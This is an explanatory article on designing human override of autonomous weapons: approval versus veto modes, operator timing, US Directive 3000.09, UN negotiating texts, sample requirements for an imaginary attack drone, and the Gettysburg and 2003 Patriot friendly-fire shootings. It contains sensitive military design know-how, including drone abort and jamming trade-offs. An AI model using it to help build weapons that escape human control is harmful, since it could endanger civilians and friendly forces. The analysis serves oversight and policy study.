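# Human override of autonomous military systems: designing for an operator to confirm, abandon or redirect an action

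## What it means to confirm, abandon or redirect a machine's action

Human override of an autonomous military system is a person's power to change what the machine does after it has chosen an action. The machine may be a ship's air-defence system, a drone, a missile that can turn towards a new target in flight, or software that recommends targets to a headquarters. In each case, the designers must decide how a person approves, stops or changes the action, and what the machine does when nobody responds.

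An operator may have only seconds to respond. In early 2024 Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US forces in the Middle East, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that an anti-ship ballistic missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen at an American destroyer flies at about 3,000 miles an hour, and that the ship's captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down. At that speed, the missile covers between 7.5 and 12.5 miles in that time. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said in the same broadcast that his crew can see such a missile one to two minutes out, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Neither officer described how the ship's combat system presents the shot, but it is reasonable to treat what reaches the captain as a proposal to fire a ready missile at a track approaching the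 ship.

An engagement like this is a chain of steps. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists several, including acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to human operators, ranking them and timing the shot. Soldiers call the chain "detect-to-engage", or the kill chain. A checkpoint is any point in the chain where a person can decide what happens next, such as the captain's window of 9 to 15 seconds, which comes late in the chain.

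### Three operations

Confirming an action means authorising what the machine has chosen to do. Abandoning it means cancelling it, before or after it has begun, and bringing the system to a safe state. Redirecting it means changing its target, route, task or method while the mission continues. The three commands require very different engineering, even if they appear as similar buttons on a control panel.

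To confirm an action, the operator must have some reason, apart from the recommendation, to think that the label on the track is right. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any.

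The US Navy lost a jet in the Red Sea in December 2024 because a captain authorised a shot on bad evidence. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two surface-to-air missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One hit its target just after the crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. The Navy's investigation found, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's system for telling friend from foe was not working and that the watchstanders on duty did not know this. Neither account describes a recommendation from the ship's software, but if the captain had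 been asked to confirm one, he would have relied on the same faulty information.

Abandoning an action needs less evidence, since doubt alone can justify it, but it requires a working link to whoever or whatever is firing and a safe state for the system to end up in. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Investigators found that the battle watch captain then gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, and The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so a very quick order might have prevented the second launch. After five minutes, an order could have protected only the third Super Hornet, which the ship had targeted but not fired on.

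Different machines have different safe states. A gun is harmless as soon as it stops firing. A missile already in the air still has to come down, so a command to abandon its attack must specify where or how its flight will end. An uncrewed ship that loses contact with its operators on shore cannot safely switch itself off in a busy strait, so its software has to bring it into what engineers call a minimum-risk condition without the operators' help.

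Redirecting also requires an alternative that the machine can still carry out and a new plan for doing so. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reported that destroyer crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to engage and with which weapon. Their options narrowed as a threat came closer. The day before the television crew visited USS Mason, another destroyer had to use its last-resort gun against a cruise missile about a mile away, a distance at which a captain has few alternatives left.

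A new target also needs its own evidence, so every redirection includes a second confirmation. The operator's new plan can conflict with one the machine is still carrying out. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a paper on software that adapts itself during a mission, warns of such conflicts and cites aircraft that crashed after the automation overrode the pilots.

### Approval mode, veto mode and full autonomy

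Engineers had terms for much of this long before diplomats took up autonomous weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 10 the computer does everything, and its program determines whether the human hears about it. The step that matters most for override is from level 5, where the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves, to level 6, where it announces the action and carries it out unless the human stops it in time.

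Level 5 is approval mode, in which the machine acts only if a person approves. Military writers call this management by consent, or "human in the loop". Level 6 is veto mode, in which the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. They call this management by exception, or "human on the loop". Under full autonomy, the machine selects and acts, and a person cannot intervene. The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a shorter scale for weapons, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt. At its third level, a program selects targets and a human must approve them before the attack. At its fourth, the program selects and engages targets, but a human supervisor can override its choices and abort the attack.

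The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are popular but imprecise. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use "on the loop" for a user who controls only the planning of the automation. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), use "in the loop" for people whom the system prompts to approve or veto every significant action, so the same label covers both approval and veto.

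A more reliable test is what the system does when no human answer arrives before the deadline. In approval mode it does nothing, while in veto mode it goes ahead. If the operator answers in time, the two modes in principle give the same result, because a yes leads to a shot and a no prevents one. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent scrutiny, can distort the answer in either mode.) But an answer may not arrive in time because the operator is looking at another screen, an enemy is jamming the link, or the reply is a second late. Designers who pick a default decide all such cases in advance, without knowing which will occur. This is also why, under the US Directive 3000.09 definition quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a weapon that can fire without further input counts as autonomous even when a supervisor can override it.

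A single level of autonomy rarely describes a whole weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh separate four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and give the example of a Samsung sentry gun, which finds targets with motion detectors but does not move or fire on its own. The level can also change during a mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) envisages airman and machine passing control back and forth, with the automation taking over by itself in limited cases, such as very short timelines or an imminent loss of life. This flexibility complicates override design because the operator needs to know, at every moment, what the system will do if they don't respond.

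Redirecting fits awkwardly on these ladders, which mostly sort systems by who starts the action and who can stop it. It fits better in research on human-machine teaming, where engineers design people and machines to depend on each other's work. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) defines such a team as humans and intelligent agents who act interdependently towards shared goals. In their work on "coactive design", Matthew Johnson and colleagues advised engineers to let each partner observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. Directability, the last of these properties, means that a person can influence the machine's behaviour while it works, and that the machine can prompt the person. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) applies the idea to spacecraft whose operators must be able to modify the machine's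 behaviour whenever needed. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes a drone that surveys an area by itself until its human partner detects a situation that calls for a moral decision and takes over. This arrangement works only if the person detects the situation soon enough.

The requirement that an operator be able to confirm, abandon or redirect an action therefore combines three ideas. Approval comes from the levels of automation, cancellation from the supervised systems one level higher, and redirection from teaming research. Annett and Giordano (2025) come close to this requirement in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, where they ask that human command keep the capacity to "initiate, monitor, intervene, redirect or terminate action". Their later essay, *Losing the Loop* (2026), adds mandatory checkpoints at defined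 thresholds of escalation.

### The time condition

Having the right button is of no use to an operator who cannot reach it in time. The operator has to notice the proposed action, understand it, decide, and transmit a command, and the command has to take effect, all before the point of no return. That is the last moment at which an abandon or redirect command can still change the outcome. Written out, with *T* as the time left before that point:

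*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(transmit) + *t*(take effect) < *T*

Annett and Giordano put the same condition in words when they ask for warnings that allow "response before consequence". Designers can meet it by shortening the time an override takes or by lengthening *T*. A clearer display shortens the time to understand, and a faster link shortens transmission. An earlier alert lengthens *T*, and so does a missile that accepts an abort command after launch, because the point of no return then moves from the launch to shortly before impact. A confirmation has its own deadline, which is the last moment at which acting would still do any good.

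The condition can leave little room. Suppose, using invented figures, that a track appears on a ship's radar and the operator has 18 seconds to act. For simplicity, assume this is the deadline both for a useful approval of a shot and for a veto. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the track, 7 to understand what it is and 4 to decide, and the command needs 1 second to travel and take effect. These add up to 15 seconds, so the operator can review the track with 3 seconds to spare.

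If two tracks appear at once with the same deadline, reviewing them in turn takes 30 seconds, but the operator has 18. When the first review ends, 3 seconds remain, only enough to notice the second track. Even if the operator notices both tracks in the same 3-second glance and studies the second while the first command is on its way, the total is still 3 + 7 + 4 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 26 seconds. To fit both reviews into 18 seconds, the operator would have to understand and decide each case in under 7 seconds instead of 11. A second operator could solve the problem, provided the two can agree who takes which track within the 3 spare seconds.

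With one operator, the second track gets whatever the default on silence prescribes.

| Mode | The second track is an enemy missile | The second track is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | The system holds fire, and the missile gets through unless another defence stops it | The system holds fire, and the aircraft flies on |
| Veto mode | The system fires and may stop the missile | The system fires on the aircraft |

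The operator contributes nothing to any of these four outcomes, although an observer of the veto-mode ship would still see a supervisor at the console. Which default does less harm depends on what the track is likely to be and on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an unreviewed track is hostile, *M* the harm from letting a missile through and *F* the harm from shooting at a friend. If the interceptor always works, firing by default has the lower expected harm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. Someone who considers the two losses equally bad should therefore prefer veto mode when *p* is above 0.5, but the threshold rises to 0.9 for someone who thinks shooting down a friend is nine times worse. The estimate of *p* comes from the same identification equipment that failed on the Gettysburg, and it is least reliable when the choice of default matters most.

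Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that inaction should be the default. He proposes that before a high-stakes action the system should wait for a limited time and abort if authorisation does not arrive, so that it never carries out an irreversible strike without permission. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before it attacks, close to protected civilian infrastructure. The argument is strong in that case, because a missed opportunity will usually do less harm than a wrong strike. It is much weaker for a destroyer under missile attack, where holding fire can be just as irreversible. Oktenli allows for this difference by letting the degree of autonomy vary with what the action affects. Similarly, Cowen and Williams favour management by consent because it keeps the operator engaged, but make an exception when there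 is almost no time to act.

ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, objects on principle to veto mode, in which an attack proceeds unless someone intervenes. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* argues that this mode undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, and that time pressure leads operators to suppress doubt and overlook missing evidence. The legal objection applies more strongly to strikes in a town than to a ship shooting at missiles over open water. The psychological objection is sound, but it also applies to approval mode, because an operator who has 18 seconds to do 15 seconds of work is under time pressure in either mode.

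Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense that by the time an operator is asked to confirm an action, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the operator little to choose. They would put less weight on that final decision and instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints that apply throughout. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system is in service, so Congress should require developers to demonstrate them before the military awards a contract. Both are right that a late checkpoint cannot repair an early design mistake. But commanders cannot write constraints in advance for every error, such as a failing data link mislabeling a particular jet, so someone must still be able to call off a shot.

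Only automatic checks are available for the second track in the example. A policy check tests an action against explicit rules, such as rules of engagement, no-strike areas or safety limits, and a computer could run one on both tracks in well under 18 seconds. A wisdom check tests whether an action the rules permit is also sensible in the circumstances. An action can pass the policy check and still fail the wisdom check because, as Oktenli points out, a series of steps that each look permissible can add up to serious harm.

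## The rules that require an operator to be able to intervene: US Directive 3000.09

Designers choosing between approval mode, veto mode and full autonomy for an American weapon must follow Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version drafted by a group that Paul Scharre led. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) describes it as the first major update since 2012. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can rewrite it without Congress.

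The directive covers armed systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to a headquarters, such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, may fall under the last exemption unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system.

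### What the 2023 text demands of a design

The directive's central rule requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The glossary defines "operator" but not "appropriate" or "judgment". The rule also doesn't specify when the judgment must take place. It covers commanders as well as operators, and the officials who review a new weapon check whether it allows for judgment both in planning its use and in using it. If judgment during planning counts, a commander who chooses a drone's target type, search area and hours of operation the evening before an attack has exercised judgment over it, even if nobody watches it happen.

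A second rule, closer to an engineering requirement, is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander allows a drone to hunt for radar vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for 40 minutes. If a vehicle it is chasing drives out of the square, the drone must break off or request operator input. If an enemy is jamming the link, no reply can arrive, so the drone must stop. Inside the square, the drone may attack without operator approval, so the lack of a reply does not stop it. If a bus parks beside the target there in minute 12, the drone is still within its time and area limits. It will stop or request input only if its designers made nearby civilians one of the "other"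 constraints before the mission and its sensors can recognise a bus.

The department requires testing to give "sufficient confidence", not certainty, that a weapon will behave this way. It does not define that confidence as a percentage.

A third rule requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This is the closest the directive comes to a general requirement for an off switch, and it applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But deactivating a function doesn't necessarily stop an attack that has already begun. Switching off a ship's automatic target selection prevents the next launch, but a missile already in the air flies on unless it was built to accept an abort command.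 The rule also sets no time limit, so a procedure of eight clear steps would satisfy it but be useless to a captain with 9 to 15 seconds to act.

For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the department's ethical principles of February 2020. The "Governable" principle requires engineers to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It doesn't require that a person hold that ability, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy it. It also applies only to unintended behaviour, so it covers malfunctions but not the wisdom check described in the previous section. A drone that attacks exactly the kind of vehicle it was built to attack is behaving as intended, even if any sensible officer would hold back at that moment.

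The directive's strictest language on override is in its glossary, which defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The last phrase restates the time condition in terms of harm. The directive has no comparable rule on redirecting a weapon to a different target during a mission. A reviewer may ask whether engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour, but that means repairing the software between missions.

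### Whether every weapon needs an override

Directive 3000.09 does not require every autonomous weapon to let an operator end an engagement under way. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones but is "not limited to" them, so the department accepts that some may lack this control. Such weapons need additional approval. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

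Non-lethal, non-kinetic devices aimed at equipment have an exemption of their own. Other weapons sort as follows.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Power to end an engagement under way | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen ship | The operator | No specific rule | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles and other objects | The machine | Part of the definition | No |
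| Operator-supervised, for any other purpose | The machine | Part of the definition | Yes, twice |
| Autonomous without operator supervision | The machine | No specific rule | Yes, twice |

A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target. Once the operator confirms, nobody has to be able to call the missile back. The category is fairly narrow because the operator must choose an individual target or a particular group, such as one flotilla. A missile programmed to find any tank of a given model does not qualify.

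The second row gives designers a reason to build an override, because a defensive weapon that has one skips both rounds of senior approval. Those officials therefore never examine whether the override works in the time available. Patriot air-defence batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, are the obvious test of the definition.

Critics and defence specialists have both concluded that the directive forbids little. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a full-page flowchart of the approvals a programme must seek, but still did not prohibit developing or deploying autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the department with being serious about having a process but called the result an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Campaigners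 instead want "meaningful human control", which would require more than room for judgment at some point in the planning.

The directive is better read as not requiring an override in every weapon. The deactivation procedures, the "Governable" principle and the duty to stop at the limits can be cited for the opposite reading, since together they show that the department expects people to be able to switch these systems off. But none of them gives a person the power to stop a particular attack that is going to plan. If the department had meant to give that power in every case, the separate category of operator-supervised weapons would have no purpose.

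A universal override would also have drawbacks. It would rule out fire-and-forget missiles and require every weapon to keep a radio link open, which an enemy could jam or, worse, imitate. The directive requires designers to guard against "unauthorized parties interfering" with a system. These are reasons to exempt some weapons, particularly fast ones with short flights, but they are weaker for a drone that circles over a town for half an hour and already carries a data link.

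In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The waiver covers the approvals and their accompanying checklist but leaves the design rules in force. A programme with a waiver would therefore still have to provide clear deactivation procedures, but the senior officials who normally verify them would not do so.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces decide what to strike. The Pentagon did not announce the change. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, and their article, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, is the main public account. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".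 It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

The word "monitoring" does not specify whether the operator can override the system. The doctrine describes veto mode if the operator can stop the action in time, and full autonomy if the operator can only watch. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

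A chapter about the future is weak evidence of what a ship or a drone unit does today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may well describe current practice accurately, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. The directive already permits machines to start an attack, with or without supervision, once the right officials have signed off, so the doctrine could come true without any change to the directive.

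Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier whose AI models run on the department's classified networks, wanted a firmer commitment. It insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, which was in effect a request for approval mode. Bloomberg reports that the two sides fell out over this.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Bloomberg, it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

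No new directive appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what the department requires. Meanwhile, work on fielding the weapons has continued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of October 2027 for a first operating capability. The deadlines listed in the article concern a commander, career fields for robotics and powers to seek from Congress, but not an operator's power to stop a weapon.

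The definitions are worth checking in any revision of the directive because they matter more for override than the rest of the text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update, in a debate with no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". If the revisers merged operator-supervised weapons into the general class of autonomous ones, the directive's only clear language on ending an engagement in time could disappear without anyone arguing against it.

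### The United Nations text

Governments have been negotiating over the same problem in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked from a draft text. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), addresses override more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. Under this draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate such a weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

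"Timely" improves on the American deactivation rule, which sets no time requirement, but "and/or" undoes much of that improvement. A drone that nobody can contact after launch would comply if a timer shut it down after an hour, even though a timer cannot react if a bus appears. The wording is also weaker because it uses "should" where the directive uses "will".

Under another clause relevant to redirection, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Under this wording, a weapon that had found no tanks could not switch to targeting trucks on its own. The draft does not address whether a person must be able to order such a change.

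The delegations disagreed over how much human involvement the text should require. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American representatives argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards, which could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. In a statement in a UN transcript, Türkiye accepted the references to control and judgment on the understanding that they do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Taken literally, this wording is compatible with a duty to provide an abort command, because an operator can have the power to stop an attack without steering the weapon at every moment.

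The group adopted its final report by consensus after a week of talks that ended late at night. Its chair gave the date as 4 September when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting recorded by the UN (2026). Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. The negotiators had gone through several drafts. The meeting's document list, published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, includes another rolling text from June and draft reports from July and September.

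According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it dropped several provisions at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the deletions, so it may have survived. The list does include the references to design and development, where the December draft had required states to take its measures into account. This deletion matters for override because an operator cannot use an abort command that engineers left out, and a rule that covers only the use of weapons applies after engineers have made that choice.

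In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on a set of rules, but any state can block a decision under the convention's consensus rule. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend whether it should be binding, and that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty "is still open". For at least two more years, no treaty devoted to autonomous weapons will require manufacturers to let an operator interrupt one.

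### From a policy phrase to a testable requirement

Engineers cannot test "appropriate" or "timely" until someone defines them as quantities. The Department of Defense recognises this and has assigned its research chief and its chief AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, which include the ability to disengage. There are few examples in the published literature for them to follow.

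*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, drawn from 14 standards, technical reports and papers, into 21 subcategories. The researchers then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. The subcategory "Override and Shut-Down Capabilities" contained 11 requirements in the first set and 4 in the second, or about 3% and 1%. Of the 58 defence and security requirements in the second set, 11 dealt with ranges or levels of automation and one dealt with override or shutdown. The researchers also found few requirements for failure recovery and restarting, and call this scarcity a genuine gap in specification. Their sources are public and mostly Western, and military programmes keep many specifications private, so the unpublished documents may be better. But engineers who rely on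 published examples will find very few requirements for stopping an automated system.

According to their entry for override, an operator needs the capability when the system presents a risk or when "redirection is needed", and the override must not inadvertently harm the crew or the vehicle. For a weapon, it should also not harm the people underneath. Under the sample requirement, which comes from an earlier report by the research organisation MITRE, a system must give its operator "the capability to override the automation and assume partial or full manual control". This is a reasonable start, since it specifies who acts and what the system must allow. But a tester could not fail a system on it, because it sets no deadline, end state, operating conditions or pass mark.

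The taxonomy has another limitation for military use. Mavridou and colleagues match their categories to Sheridan's ten levels of automation and place level 5 (approval mode) and level 6 (veto mode) together under "shared" work. A requirement for a weapon therefore has to state separately whether the weapon acts if the operator does not respond.

The following samples are for an imaginary attack drone that searches for vehicles, proposes one to its operator over a data link and destroys itself when it hits the vehicle. All the figures are invented. A real programme would derive them from the weapon's speed, the data link and trials with operators.

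The requirement for confirming an attack gives content to "appropriate levels of human judgment":

> The drone shall show the operator each proposed target, with the image and position used to identify it, at least 20 seconds before the last moment an attack can succeed. It shall attack only after the operator approves that target, and shall keep circling if no answer arrives. In trials at full workload, operators shall reject at least 90% of wrongly identified targets before the deadline.

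The 20 seconds are the 15 the operator needed in the earlier example, plus a margin of 5. The requirement in the last sentence is the hardest to test, because it covers the person and the machine together. If testers make one proposal in ten wrong, a trial of 300 proposals contains only 30 errors. An operator who catches 27 of them scores 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Planting more errors would narrow the range but also make operators more suspicious than they are likely to be in the field.

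For abandoning an attack, the model is the glossary's demand that operators be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs:

> From the start of its attack until 3 seconds before predicted impact, the drone shall turn away from the target within 1 second of the operator's abandon command, make its warhead safe and fly to a holding area clear of people. It shall do so in at least 99% of attempts, under the heaviest jamming in the programme's test plan.

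Testers can claim 99% reliability with 95% confidence if they see 299 successes and no failures. If the drone failed 1% of the time, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 attempts. Most attempts would have to take place in simulation, so the programme would also need evidence that the simulated link behaves like the real one.

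This requirement still needs to specify what the drone does if the link drops completely after the operator has approved the attack. If the drone turns away, an enemy with a good jammer can defeat every attack. If it carries on, the operator can no longer withdraw approval. The directive does not specify which it should do. It requires designers to reduce the consequences of failures, including jamming and degraded communications, to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A programme would have to choose, and testing both options would at least show its commanders the consequences of their choice.

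The requirement for redirecting builds on the duty to obtain operator input before continuing:

> When the operator names a new target, the drone shall break off its attack on the old one within 1 second and report within 3 seconds whether it can reach the new one within its approved area and remaining flight time. It shall attack the new target only after the operator confirms it. If it cannot reach the target, or no confirmation arrives, it shall circle. In 299 trials it shall never attack a target that the operator has abandoned.

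The final sentence guards against a drone that fails to find its new target and goes back to the old one because the earlier approval is still in its memory. The drawback of the first sentence is that the drone gives up a possible hit before anyone knows whether the alternative is feasible. A designer could reverse the order and let the attack continue during the check, but every second of checking would then bring the drone closer to a target that its operator no longer wants to hit.

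The phrase "inside its approved area" gives the commander's limit priority over the operator's latest order. An operator may have an excellent reason to pursue a vehicle 200 metres outside the area, but this requirement prevents the drone from doing so until the commander changes the limit. Directive 3000.09 refers to "commander and operator intentions" as though they were always the same, and includes no rule for which takes priority when they differ.

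## Stopping an air-defence engagement in seconds: the Patriot shootings of 2003

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that defends a base or vehicle does not need senior review if its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The US Army's Patriot, an air and missile defence system that entered service in 1984, appears to meet that condition. Its operators can block a launch or abort a missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries nevertheless shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board.

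### How a Patriot battery engages a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station for its crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, divides an engagement into four steps. First, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for instance as a ballistic missile. Second, the crew adds information from outside the system and applies the rules of engagement. The third step is the decision to fire, and the fourth is the missile's flight to its target.

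The Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an approval mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, a veto mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where the same logic could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. Hawley also criticises the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement.

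When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Hawley heard reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came to trust automatic mode and cut its crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley set out the dangers in an unpublished paper. A member of the Army team that investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

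### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board's inquiry in enough detail to reconstruct the last minute or so of the flight.

The Tornado's pilot had just begun his descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It was heading straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They interrogated the track with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and their missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

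The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, but their IFF check was weaker than it looked. The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a hostile missile, so the crew was counting the same evidence twice. The Tornado failed to reply because of a fault in its equipment, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning.

The crew had few other ways to check. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. These might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set. Battalion headquarters could have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

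Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the RAF board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In semi-automatic mode the crew could have waited by withholding approval, but in automatic mode they would have had to halt the engagement. The ministry does not specify the mode. Its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests that they approved the launch, whereas Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic. In either mode, the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and nothing on their screen gave them a reason to wait.

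### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. If nobody acted, no missile would launch, so a veto-mode system now had the default of an approval mode.

The arrangement failed in April. Hawley provides the sequence of events, though not the clock times:

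1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the predicted target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it homed in on the F/A-18.

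The pilot who died was Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

If the tactical director had given no order, the launchers would have stayed on standby and the F/A-18 would have flown on. He could also have had the batteries switch to semi-automatic mode before he readied them. But he either did not know that they were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, that in this mode an order to ready a launcher was in practice an order to fire.

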